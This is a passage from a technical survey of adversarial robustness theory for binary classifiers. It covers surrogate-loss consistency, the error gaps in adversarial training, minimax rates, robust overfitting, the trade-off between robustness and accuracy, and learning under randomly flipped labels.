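where 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. The bound requires M(1/2 − a) to be below φ(0). For the logistic loss, the excess loss is multiplied by 7 if the less likely label never has a probability above 10% after the attack, by 20 if the limit is 25%, and by about 520 if it is 45%. As a approaches zero the factor grows without limit. The condition applies to the attacked data, and clean data with confident labels do not guarantee it: in Frank's example with probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 and no gap, the attack creates exact ties.

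The same bound holds with a = 0, on any distribution, for losses that meet the 2023 criterion. For the ρ-margin loss, this gives a factor of 5.2. The direct argument gave a factor of 1, so the general constant is not the best possible for this loss.

A third bound applies to convex losses whenever the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, even if p* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2. It depends on how much of the attacked data has p* near 1/2, and it can be extremely weak. In the Gaussian example at r = σ, it guarantees a robust error within 10 percentage points of the minimum only once the logistic loss is within about 10⁻¹¹ of its minimum. Without an adversary, a classical bound by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe gives the same guarantee for ordinary error on any distribution once the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum. Part of the difference may come from the method of proof,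 since the paper attributes some of its constants to the proof technique and leaves open whether the bounds can be improved.

### How much the counterexample matters in practice

The ball example is extreme because its two classes are identical, so even the best classifier can only guess, and Frank calls it atypical. The uniform example is less contrived, because its labels are certain and a threshold separates the classes. But it relies on an exact balance, in which shifting the boundary trades errors on one class for errors on the other at equal rates over a whole interval. If the density of the inputs varied slightly, one threshold would usually be better than its neighbours. In several of Frank's one-dimensional examples with unequal class weights, uniqueness fails at only a few radii. Smooth distributions with a unique Bayes classifier plausibly also have a unique robust Bayes classifier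 at small radii, but nobody has established general conditions for this, and there is no general method for checking it in more than one dimension.

The reasoning behind Frank's theorem also bounds the robust error when uniqueness fails. If the loss is consistent for ordinary error, the robust error cannot converge to more than twice the robust Bayes error as the adversarial training loss approaches its minimum. Where one label is strictly more likely after an optimal attack, a classifier with near-minimal loss predicts that label on nearly all the data. Its remaining excess error can come only from data where the two labels are equally likely. Every classifier misclassifies at least half of this tied data, and the worst misclassifies all of it. The ball (robust error of 100% against a robust Bayes error of 50%) and the uniform example (20% against 10%) both reach the bound.

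Inconsistency is therefore unlikely to be the main reason image classifiers fail under attack. The best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 had a robust error of at least 26%. Even if its training had minimised a convex loss perfectly, inconsistency could explain that error only if the robust Bayes error were at least 13%. This assumes that the limit carries over from two classes to ten, and Frank does not settle the question of consistency for more than two classes. If the classes are more than 2r apart, as they are in the CIFAR-10 training images at the usual radius, the logistic loss has no consistency problem, and any failure must come from limited data, an imperfect search for perturbations or a loss still above its minimum.

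Changing the cut-off may also fix the problem while keeping the convex loss. The bad classifiers depend on cutting the score at exactly zero, where the loss does not determine the signs. In the uniform example, cutting at 0.5 turns the striped classifier into a threshold at 0.1, which is optimal. In the ball example, any cut outside the range from −1/n to 1/n gives a constant classifier. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Li and Telgarsky proved a bound for convex losses in 2023 that holds when the learner may choose the cut-off after training. Near-ties are still a practical concern. When the attacked labels are almost evenly split, a tiny gap in the loss can correspond to a large gap in robust error, and training may stop before it has settled on the better prediction.

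## What adversarial training reaches with finite data

Even with a loss that is consistent for the distribution at hand, a trained classifier can miss the robust Bayes error for four other reasons. Let J(f) be the average adversarial loss of a classifier f over the whole distribution, and Jₙ(f) its average over the n training examples. Let J′ₙ(f) be the average that the attack used in training actually finds. It is never above Jₙ(f), because an imperfect search can only miss harmful perturbations. If f is the trained classifier and g is the best classifier in the same class, then J(f) exceeds the lowest possible J by at most the sum of

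- the approximation gap, J(g) − lowest possible J, which is positive when the class is too poor,
- the estimation gap, [J(f) − Jₙ(f)] + [Jₙ(g) − J(g)], which arises because the sample differs from the distribution,
- the optimisation gap, J′ₙ(f) − J′ₙ(g), which remains if training stops above the minimum,
- the attack gap, Jₙ(f) − J′ₙ(f), which measures what the training attack missed.

More data shrinks the estimation gap but doesn't necessarily affect the others. The attack gap is the hardest to notice because the training loss doesn't include it. Training can lower J′ₙ by making successful attacks on f harder to find instead of making f more robust.

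### A setting in which all four gaps close

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, prove that adversarial training can reach the lowest possible adversarial logistic loss on any two-class distribution with bounded inputs, even if the labels are noisy. Their network has one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (c/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

The signs aⱼ are random and stay fixed, and c scales the output. Gradient descent trains only the weights wⱼ, starting from random normal values. Before each step, an idealised attack finds the worst perturbation of every training input. Training stops once the weights have moved a set distance from their starting values, and the learner keeps the weights with the lowest training loss up to that point.

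The proof compares the trained network with a reference network whose weights lie within a distance B of the starting values. Earlier proofs typically showed that the training loss approaches zero, but under attack even the best classifier may have a high loss. Let s be the step size, T the number of steps and d the number of input dimensions. Apart from constants, logarithms and a factor close to 1 on the reference network's loss, the trained network's loss exceeds the reference network's by at most

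B²/(sT) + cB(d + √(rm))/√n + cB^(4/3) d^(1/3)/m^(1/6).

The three terms are the optimisation gap, the estimation gap and the error from treating the network as a linear function of its weights. The attack gap is zero by assumption. Li and Telgarsky close the approximation gap by letting the width m grow. Wide networks can approximate any continuous function, and continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial loss of any measurable function.

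Increasing the width also enlarges the estimation gap whenever r is positive, so the network must grow more slowly than the training set, for example like √n. If the complexity of the reference network stays fixed, coming within ε of the optimum takes a width of order 1/ε⁸ and a sample of order 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε takes about 1,000 times as much data. Without an adversary, the estimation term doesn't depend on the width, and four times as much data is enough to halve ε. These are upper bounds, and actual training may need far less.

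The assumption of an optimal attack fails in practice. Li and Telgarsky know of no efficient algorithm that finds the worst perturbation, and they leave open whether training with a weaker attack, such as projected gradient descent, would give a similar guarantee. Early stopping is realistic, but their proof stops training very early, while the weights are still so close to their starting values that the network is almost linear in them. Staying this close prevents gradient descent from getting stuck and limits how closely the network can fit the sample. Li and Telgarsky expect that practitioners would stop much later. The stopping distance also depends on the unknown distribution, although a validation set could be used instead to decide when to stop. Practical networks also usually have many layers and far more parameters than training examples.

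This guarantee concerns the logistic loss. If the learner chooses the best cut-off for the score after training, the robust error exceeds the robust Bayes error by at most 1.22 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 therefore still allows a gap of about 12 percentage points between the two errors.

### How many examples per dimension

Linear classifiers make it possible to study the estimation gap alone. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance r, the worst perturbation points directly against the weight vector w. The adversarial loss of an example is therefore

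loss(y w·x − r‖w‖).

No search for the worst-case attack is needed, so there is no attack gap. The training problem is convex, so gradient descent can close the optimisation gap. If the classes are equally likely Gaussians with the same covariance, the robust Bayes classifier is linear, so there is no approximation gap either.

Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derive the exact error of such classifiers as n and d grow with n/d fixed. Simulations in 200 dimensions agree closely with their formulas. The robust error falls as n/d grows and approaches the robust Bayes error.

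A simpler learner gives an idea of the sizes involved. Place the two class means at distance 2σ on opposite sides of the origin in d dimensions, with noise σ in every direction. The learner reverses the sign of every input with label −1 and uses the average of all the inputs as its weights. (Adversarial training with a linear loss and weights of fixed length gives the same direction.) In high dimensions, the cosine of the angle between these weights and the best direction is about 2/√(4 + d/n), which gives

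| Examples per dimension | Ordinary error | Robust error at r = σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.9% | 33.9% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 21.5% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 16.5% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 15.9% |

With one example for every four dimensions, the ordinary error is 5.6 percentage points above its limit and the robust error is 18 points above its limit. A badly estimated direction reduces the distance between the data and the boundary, and the adversary then reduces it further.

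Taheri and colleagues prove that, for Euclidean perturbations no longer than the distance from the origin to a class mean, the robust error reaches its limit for every training radius in the same range, including zero. When noise is equal in all directions, this is expected because the same linear classifier is optimal at every radius. The training radius matters when data are limited. In their examples with a limit on each coordinate's change, the best training radius was usually larger than the radius of the test attack, and it increased with fewer examples per dimension.

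The ordinary error also depends on both quantities. With very few examples per dimension, every training radius gave about the same ordinary error. Adversarial training lowered this error with somewhat more data and raised it with a great deal of data. An experiment at a single sample size could therefore make adversarial training appear either to help or to harm ordinary accuracy.

### The part that no amount of data removes

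When p(x) may have any smooth shape, Zhang and colleagues determine how quickly the best possible learner can improve. They consider inputs in a unit cube whose density lies between two positive constants, and describe each distribution by two numbers:

- The smoothness β limits how fast p(x) can change. For β up to 1, p(x) and p(x′) differ by at most a constant times ‖x − x′‖^β.
- The margin exponent α limits how much of the data is ambiguous. The probability that p(x) lies within t of 1/2 is at most a constant times t^α.

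They then ask for the minimax rate, meaning the expected excess error of the best learner on the worst distribution in this family. They measure the excess from the Bayes error, so it includes the unavoidable harm from the adversary. If p(x) is equally smooth in every direction and αβ is below 1, the rate is

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

Only the first term depends on n. For β = 1 and α = ½, the sum becomes n^(−1.5/(2+d)) + r^0.75, so halving the radius reduces the second term by about 40%. Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal for a million examples at r = 0.0001 in one dimension and at r = 0.1 in ten dimensions. The adversary accounts for most of the excess error at larger radii, but more data still helps considerably at smaller ones.

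The exponent 0.75 comes from distributions in which p(x) crosses 1/2 many times. Suppose that p(x) depends on one coordinate only. Take an interval in which p(x) is above 1/2 by about h^β on a stretch of length h, and below 1/2 by the same amount on another stretch of length h. A classifier has two options there:

1. It can erase the detail and predict one label throughout. It then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on one of the stretches, which costs about h × h^β = h^(β+1) in ordinary error.
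2. It can retain the detail and change its prediction somewhere in the interval. Inputs near the change are then vulnerable, and their probability is of order r.

Either way, the interval adds a loss of at least a constant times the smaller of h^(β+1) and r. The two are equal at h = r^(1/(β+1)). Because p(x) stays close to 1/2 on all such intervals, the margin condition limits their total length to about h^(αβ). About h^(αβ−1) intervals therefore fit, each adding a loss of about r.

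With β = 1 and α = ½, h is √r and the number of intervals is about r^(−1/4), so the total added error is r^0.75. At r = 0.0001, there are about 10 intervals of width 0.01, and together they add about 0.001 to the error, ten times as much as a single boundary would. Knowing p(x) exactly does not help, because the classifier still has to erase or retain each detail.

This is the worst case, and many distributions are easier. The one-dimensional Gaussian example has only one boundary, and a small r increases the error in proportion to r. Zhang and colleagues find the same linear rate for their whole family when αβ is above 1. If smoothness differs between directions, the term in r depends on the least smooth one. Extra smoothness in other directions can speed up learning, but it doesn't reduce the order of the adversary's effect.

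The learner that attains the rate divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell and predicts 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. It does not use adversarial training. Its cells are at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide, which smooths away details too narrow to defend. Since β is unknown in practice, a second version tries many cell widths and keeps the one with the lowest robust error on held-out data.

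Zhang and colleagues compared an implementation of this version with adversarially trained neural networks on 569 breast-tumour cases, using three measurements per case. Averaged over 17 attack radii and 100 random splits of the data, the robust error was 6.4% for their method, 6.8% for standard adversarial training and 7.0% for TRADES. On this small problem, adversarial training thus had an error close to that of a method with an optimal rate, but no theorem guarantees that the errors will be close on other problems.

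### When adversarial training increases the robust error

With very few examples, adversarial training can do worse than ordinary training even on the robust error it is meant to reduce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) for attacks that act directly on the informative part of the input.

In one of their linear examples, the first of 1,000 coordinates is +6 for one label and −6 for the other. The remaining 999 contain standard normal noise. The adversary may move the first coordinate by up to 4, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate has a robust error of zero. Training with the logistic loss approaches the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest training input. Its weights on the signal and on the noise are in the ratio

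(6 − training radius) : γ,

where γ is the largest margin that the noise alone can give on the training set. Adversarial training moves the training inputs closer together along the first coordinate, so the learner relies more on noise that happens to separate its sample. The resulting robust error is

Φ(−(6 − training radius)(6 − 4)/γ).

With 50 training examples, γ is about 4.4, and the robust error is 0.3% after ordinary training and 18% after adversarial training at radius 4. With 500 examples, noise separates the sample much less well, γ falls to about 1, and both robust errors are below 0.01%.

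Clarysse and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They used the Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting photographs of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds, to train a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large image collection. In one attack, the adversary changed only the bird's brightness. With 20 training images, the robust error rose as the training radius increased, because the network changed its prediction slightly less often under attack but its ordinary error rose by more. The harm persisted with standard remedies such as early stopping. Adversarial training began to help at about 200 images, or at 50 when the adversary blurred the bird instead.

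On small subsets of CIFAR-10, where the adversary covered a 2 × 2 square of the image, searching more thoroughly for the worst square during training increased the robust error. Closing the attack gap can thus enlarge the estimation gap. These results concern small samples and attacks aimed at the object itself, so they do not contradict the usual benefit of adversarial training against small pixel changes on full datasets.

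*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a different problem that occurs with large datasets, called robust overfitting. The paper reports training a network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per value. The network's robust error on test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction of the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The optimisation gap was shrinking, but the estimation gap grew faster. In ordinary deep learning, test performance usually keeps improving or levels off with further training.

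| Dataset | Largest change per value | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Rice and colleagues picked the lowest errors using the test set, so these figures slightly overstate what early stopping achieves with a separate validation set. Even so, with early stopping, the original form of adversarial training matched TRADES, whose published robust error was 43.4%. Smoother learning-rate schedules, larger networks, regularisation and ordinary data augmentation did not do better than early stopping. Only additional unlabelled images improved on it, and even then the robust error varied widely between passes through the data.

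Later progress also relied on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used synthetic images to train their 2024 network, which reached a robust error of 26% at the same radius. The 2020 figures therefore reflect an early stage of the method, not the lowest robust error possible on CIFAR-10.

### When the class or the computation is the obstacle

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that some hypothesis classes cannot be learned robustly from any amount of data if the learner must return a member of the class. They also proved that every class with a finite VC dimension can be learned robustly in the realizable case if the learner may return a classifier from outside the class (improper learning).

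A small example shows how a learner that must choose a hypothesis from its class can fail. Suppose 300 inputs lie more than 2r apart and all have label 1. For every set S of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one hypothesis that predicts 1 everywhere except at 100 points, one within r of each input in S. No two hypotheses share an exceptional point, so the VC dimension is only 1.

If S is chosen at random and the data are drawn uniformly from the 200 inputs outside it, the hypothesis belonging to S has a robust error of zero. But after 100 training examples, at least 200 inputs remain unseen, and the data don't show which of them are in S. Any hypothesis the learner returns from the class leaves 100 inputs vulnerable. Even if none of these appeared in training, on average at least 50 lie outside S, so the expected robust error is at least 50/200, or 25%. A learner that may leave the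 class can predict 1 everywhere and make no errors. With larger copies of the construction placed side by side, no fixed sample size is enough for a learner restricted to the class.

Adversarial training always returns a classifier from the class it trains, so it fails on this example however well it minimises the training loss. Nobody would choose this class in practice, and adding the constant classifier would fix the problem. But the example shows that a guarantee for ordinary error, that minimising training error works whenever the VC dimension is finite, does not extend to robust error.

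Computation can be an obstacle even when data are plentiful. For networks like those of Li and Telgarsky, finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. For linear classifiers, a simple formula gives the worst perturbation, but when no linear classifier fits the data perfectly, finding the one with the fewest training errors is also NP-hard. Efficient methods for special input distributions avoid this problem by returning a more complicated classifier, such as the sign of a polynomial. Its boundary may wind through the data, leaving many inputs vulnerable even though its ordinary error is low.

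Lange and Vasilyan (2025) found an algorithm that controls both quantities. According to Zhang and colleagues, it works for isotropic log-concave distributions with light tails, which include the standard normal distribution. With high probability, the learned classifier's ordinary error is at most O(ε) above that of the best linear classifier, and the probability that an input lies within r of a point the learned classifier labels differently is O(r + ε). Its robust error is therefore at most O(r + ε) above the best linear classifier's ordinary error.

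A linear classifier is vulnerable in a strip of width 2r, which has probability at most 2r under these distributions, so the algorithm's guarantee is of the same order. The guarantee does not ensure the lowest robust error, because the constant hidden in O(r + ε) may allow the adversary's effect to be several times larger than necessary. It is also relative only to linear classifiers, and the robust Bayes classifier may be much better than any of them.

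## What robustness costs in ordinary error

A classifier with the lowest possible robust error must sometimes make more ordinary errors than the Bayes classifier. In Frank's example of two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads, the robust Bayes classifier at r = 0.5 uses a wider interval, which lowers the robust error from 51.9% to 45.5% but raises the ordinary error from 33.9% to 38.9%. Neither more data nor better training can remove this five-point increase, because each classifier already minimizes its own kind of error. In the Gaussian example with means at ±2σ, however, robustness adds no ordinary error for any r up to 2σ, because the threshold at 0 minimizes both kinds.

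### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution for which robustness greatly increases ordinary error. The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. One feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other features is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean of m times the label, where m is small.

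Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and m = 0.03. A single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The Bayes classifier uses both kinds of feature and has an error of 0.05%.

An adversary that can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, so that the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is then 0.6%. The change is far too small to disguise the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

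No classifier can have both advantages. Consider an example with label +1 whose reliable feature is correct. After the attack it looks exactly like a clean example with label −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Examples of the first kind make up 95% of the data and examples of the second kind 5%. Each percentage point of ordinary error on the second kind therefore buys at most 19 points of robust accuracy on the first. Attacked examples whose reliable feature is wrong offer a much worse exchange. If the reliable feature is correct with probability a, it follows that

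robust accuracy ≤ a/(1 − a) × ordinary error.

When a = 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% ordinary accuracy, the bound is 95%, and the classifier that uses only the reliable feature attains it.

The argument depends crucially on the attack radius r being at least 2m, twice the mean of a weak feature. At r = m/2, the weak features remain useful under attack, and the robust Bayes classifier has a robust error of 2.1% and an ordinary error of 0.11%, only 0.06 percentage points above the Bayes error. The argument also requires the reliable feature to be imperfect, because otherwise a classifier could use it alone and make no ordinary or robust errors.

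Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker ones improved ordinary accuracy but reduced robustness. This supports the mechanism for linear classifiers, but the same tradeoff may not apply to nonlinear ones.

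### Unequal classes

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, show that a cost can arise even with a single feature, if one class is more common than the other. Let label 1 have probability π and mean μ, let label 0 have mean −μ, and let both standard deviations be 1. With q = ln((1 − π)/π), the best thresholds are

- q/(2μ) for ordinary error,
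- q/(2(μ − r)) for robust error, when r is below μ.

The second formula replaces μ in the first with μ − r, because the adversary can shift each class toward the other by r. After this shift, an input is weaker evidence of its label, so the best classifier relies more on which label is more common. If the classes are balanced, q is zero and both thresholds are at 0. Otherwise the thresholds differ for every positive r, and no classifier minimises both errors.

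In one of their examples, μ = 1, r = 0.5 and 20% of inputs have label 1. The formulas then give these errors:

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (best for ordinary error) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| 1.39 (best for robust error) | 13.7% | 18.6% |

The Bayes classifier has a higher error under attack than a classifier that always predicts 0, which has an error of 20%. A threshold at 1 achieves three quarters of the possible gain in robustness with a quarter of the increase in ordinary error that the full gain requires. This is typical near the threshold that minimizes ordinary error, where a small shift hardly changes that error.

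A more complicated classifier cannot escape this trade-off. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for any classifier, some threshold is at least as good on both errors:

1. Replace the region where the classifier predicts 0 with a half-line, extending to the left, that has the same probability under class 1. Of all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, half-lines gain the least when enlarged by r. The adversary can therefore cause no more errors on class 1 than before.
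2. Replace the region where it predicts 1 with a half-line extending to the right, chosen in the same way under class 0.
3. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the first half-line contains at least as much of class 0 as the region it replaced. The two half-lines therefore cover the whole line, and trimming their overlap leaves a single threshold without raising either error.

The same result holds in many dimensions if the noise is equal in all directions and the adversary's changes are limited in Euclidean distance. With three classes, the best classifier can change abruptly. Dobriban and colleagues describe three normally distributed classes in a row, with the middle one making up 30% of the data. In this example, a classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, but its ordinary error is at least 30%.

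Robustness can increase ordinary error even when the classes are balanced. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the classes were balanced, but the robust Bayes classifier ignored the weak features, so its ordinary error is 2.3%, compared with a Bayes error of 0.016%. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) derives a formula that explains why, for linear classifiers and an adversary who may change every feature by up to r. Giving a feature the weight w moves each class mean away from the boundary by |w| times the size of the feature's mean, but lets the adversary move inputs back by r|w|. For the weak features, whose means equal r, these two effects cancel.

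### Choosing among robust Bayes classifiers

Classifiers that attain the robust Bayes error can differ in ordinary error. In the example from Frank where p(x) is 1/4 below zero and 3/4 above it, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has the lowest possible robust error at r = 0.1, which is 32.5%. The threshold at 0 is also the Bayes classifier, with an ordinary error of 25%, so minimizing robust error need not raise ordinary error. A learner that returns a threshold of 0.1 has an ordinary error of 27.5% and the same robust error.

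In Frank's example where only the inputs within 0.25 of zero have label 0, the Bayes error is zero. At r = 0.125, the robust Bayes error is 10%, and both of these classifiers attain it:

- predicting 1 everywhere, with an ordinary error of 10%,
- predicting 0 within 0.125 of zero and 1 elsewhere, with an ordinary error of 5%.

No robust Bayes classifier has an ordinary error below 5%, so half of the first classifier's added ordinary error is unavoidable and the other half depends on which robust Bayes classifier is chosen. The two classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy but differ in ordinary error, so uniqueness up to degeneracy does not determine the ordinary error. A learner that minimises only the robust error could return either one, but adding a small penalty for ordinary errors would favour the one with the lower ordinary error.

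Frank also bounds the increase in ordinary error in one dimension. Suppose that the Bayes classifier and a robust Bayes classifier each predict 1 on M intervals, that corresponding endpoints are at most the attack radius r apart, and that the density of each class, weighted by how common the class is, never exceeds K. The two classifiers' ordinary errors then differ by at most 4rMK, which is small for weak attacks and simple boundaries. The endpoints can be more than r apart, so the bound does not always apply. At an attack radius of 0.5, each endpoint moves by 0.99 for the two normal distributions with the same mean, and the threshold moves by 0.69 in Dobriban and colleagues' example.

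### A budget for ordinary error

A learner with finite data can also accept more ordinary error to reduce its robust error. Zhang and colleagues study the lowest robust error a learner can guarantee when its ordinary error, averaged over training sets, can exceed the Bayes error by at most b. They consider the same family of distributions as before, with smoothness β and margin exponent α, and measure both errors as the excess over the Bayes error. Their result requires β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1.

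The trade-off follows from the choice between erasing and retaining detail in p(x). If p(x) is equally smooth in all directions, the worst distributions in the family behave as follows, up to constants:

1. Erasing all details narrower than h costs h^(β(1+α)) in ordinary error. A budget of b therefore lets the learner erase details up to a width of h = b^(1/(β(1+α))).
2. About h^(αβ−1) wider details remain, each adding about r to the robust error as before, so the adversary's total contribution is about r × h^(αβ−1). A larger budget allows a larger h and so reduces this amount.

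The curve is flat at both ends. Details narrower than r make no further difference to the order of the adversary's effect, and beyond h = r^(1/(β+1)) erasing a detail costs more than defending it. For β = 1, α = ½ and r = 0.0001, ignoring constants, this gives

| Budget for ordinary error above the Bayes error | Adversary's contribution to the robust error |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 or less | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 |
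| 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 or more | 0.001 |

The usual error from limited data, n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), adds to this. No learner can guarantee a budget below that order, so the smaller budgets in the table require very large samples. In one dimension, a budget of 0.001 requires about a million examples.

A learner that achieves the optimal rate for ordinary error uses the smallest budget its data allow. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a learner cannot also achieve the optimal robust rate if the adversary's radius r shrinks toward zero more slowly than n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)) as n grows. At smaller radii, the error from limited data outweighs the adversary's effect, so a learner can achieve both rates.

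For β = 1, α = ½ and d = 1, the conflict occurs when r is much larger than n^(−2/3). Zhang and colleagues work out the case r = n^(−1/2), where the best robust error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount of order n^(−3/8), but a learner with the optimal ordinary rate can guarantee only an excess of order n^(−1/3). The ratio between the two is n^(1/24), which grows so slowly that it is only 1.8 with a million examples.

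These guarantees apply to the worst distribution in the family, and on an easier one a single learner may keep both errors low. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with 400 examples in which p(x) crossed 1/2 only once. Choosing their classifier's cell width by its robust error instead of its ordinary error substantially lowered the robust error at larger radii and raised the ordinary error only modestly. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and several crossings, the results followed the predicted curve, which is flat at each end and declines in between.

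### Whether image classes are far enough apart

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually make more ordinary errors than normally trained ones. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that this increase in error is not inherent in the data. They start from the fact that no trade-off exists when all inputs of different classes are more than 2r apart, because a classifier that predicts the label of the nearer class then makes neither ordinary nor robust errors.

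They then measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in four datasets, using the largest change to any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training images | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
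| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

Every distance between classes is more than twice the attack radius. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because its normally distributed features can take any value and its reliable feature sometimes doesn't match the label.

Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the higher ordinary error of robust models to current training methods. On CIFAR-10, normal training gave an ordinary error of 6.2%, and TRADES gave 15.5% at its strongest robustness setting. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered the ordinary error of TRADES slightly, to 15.3%, and its robust error under a projected gradient descent attack from 51.4% to 47.7%. On SVHN, dropout reduced both errors more clearly. Because both errors could still fall together, TRADES alone had not reached the point where lowering one requires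 raising the other, so at least part of its extra ordinary error was avoidable.

The distances are weaker evidence, because a sample can be well separated even when the distribution is not, as with the random points in a 100-dimensional cube. If each image consisted of 3,072 such random values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and a coin toss decided its label, the smallest distance between differently labelled images in a sample of 50,000 would almost certainly exceed 0.9. That is more than four times the distance measured on CIFAR-10. Test images would be just as far from the training images, so checking them too does not help.

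Real images are much less random than this, so the distances between them may be more informative, but nobody knows how much more. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on the distribution, but they suggest that close pairs are at least rare enough not to appear in the test sets. Some did appear in the training data. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including duplicates with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of such duplicates. These may be labelling mistakes, but strict separation allows no exceptions. It also implies a Bayes error of zero, which conflicts with the soft-label estimates of 3% to 5% for CIFAR-10.

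A classifier can be robust without any increase in ordinary error, even when some images are ambiguous, if the Bayes classifier has the margin that Suggala and colleagues describe, so that its prediction stays the same within r of almost every image. Images that lie between two classes, such as a dog that looks like a cat, are the most likely to violate this condition. Yang and colleagues note that standard datasets contain few such images and warn that relying on curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

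## Mislabelled training data: random and input-dependent label noise

When some training labels are wrong, a classifier's noisy error is how often its predictions differ from labels from the faulty source (Diochnos's disagreement rate), and its clean error is its ordinary error.

### Labels flipped at random

Suppose that chance flips each label with probability ρ, where ρ is below 1/2 and the same for every example. The noisy label at x is then 1 with probability

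(1 − ρ)p(x) + ρ(1 − p(x)) = ½ + (1 − 2ρ)(p(x) − ½).

This is above 1/2 exactly where p(x) is, so the flips leave the Bayes classifier unchanged. A classifier contradicts a noisy label if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and chance has flipped the label. Therefore

noisy error = (1 − ρ) × clean error + ρ × (1 − clean error) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × clean error.

The equation also holds for the Bayes classifier, so the noisy Bayes error is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times the clean one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

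clean excess error = noisy excess error / (1 − 2ρ),

where each excess is relative to the Bayes error on the same kind of labels.

If the Bayes error is 5% and each binary label is flipped at random with probability 20%, the Bayes error on the noisy labels is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. The best classifier seems to misclassify that share of examples, but its error on clean labels is still 5%. A classifier with a noisy error of 26% is 3 points worse than the best one on noisy labels and 5 points worse on clean labels.

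A learner that sees only noisy labels cannot tell how much of the 23% comes from the flips. If the more common noisy label has a probability of 77% at every input, the clean Bayes error could be 23% with no flips, 5% with 20% flips, or zero with 23% flips. The Bayes classifier is the same in all three cases, so the learner can find it without knowing its error rate on clean labels. If the learner knows that its class contains a rule with no clean errors, it can work out the flip rate, because the lowest noisy error in the class is then ρ.

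Flips do increase the amount of data a learner needs. Suppose a class has N hypotheses, one of them perfect on clean labels. Empirical risk minimisation can fail only if some hypothesis with clean error above ε makes no more mistakes on the noisy sample than the perfect one. Only examples on which the two disagree matter, and the bad hypothesis gains on such an example only if chance has flipped its label. It must therefore find at least as many flipped labels as intact ones among these examples. A Chernoff bound, a standard bound on unlikely averages, shows that this has probability at most

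exp(−εn(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)))).

It follows that n = ln(N/δ) / [ε(1 − 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)))] examples are enough. With 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, n is 991 without label flips, as before, 4,952 with 20% flips and about 49,000 with 40% flips. Near ρ = 1/2, n grows like 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Diochnos proves a simpler bound with the same dependence on ρ but with 1/ε² in place of 1/ε, which requires about 589,000 examples at 20% flips. He credits Philip Laird with the improvement to 1/ε.

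### Flip rates that vary below a bound

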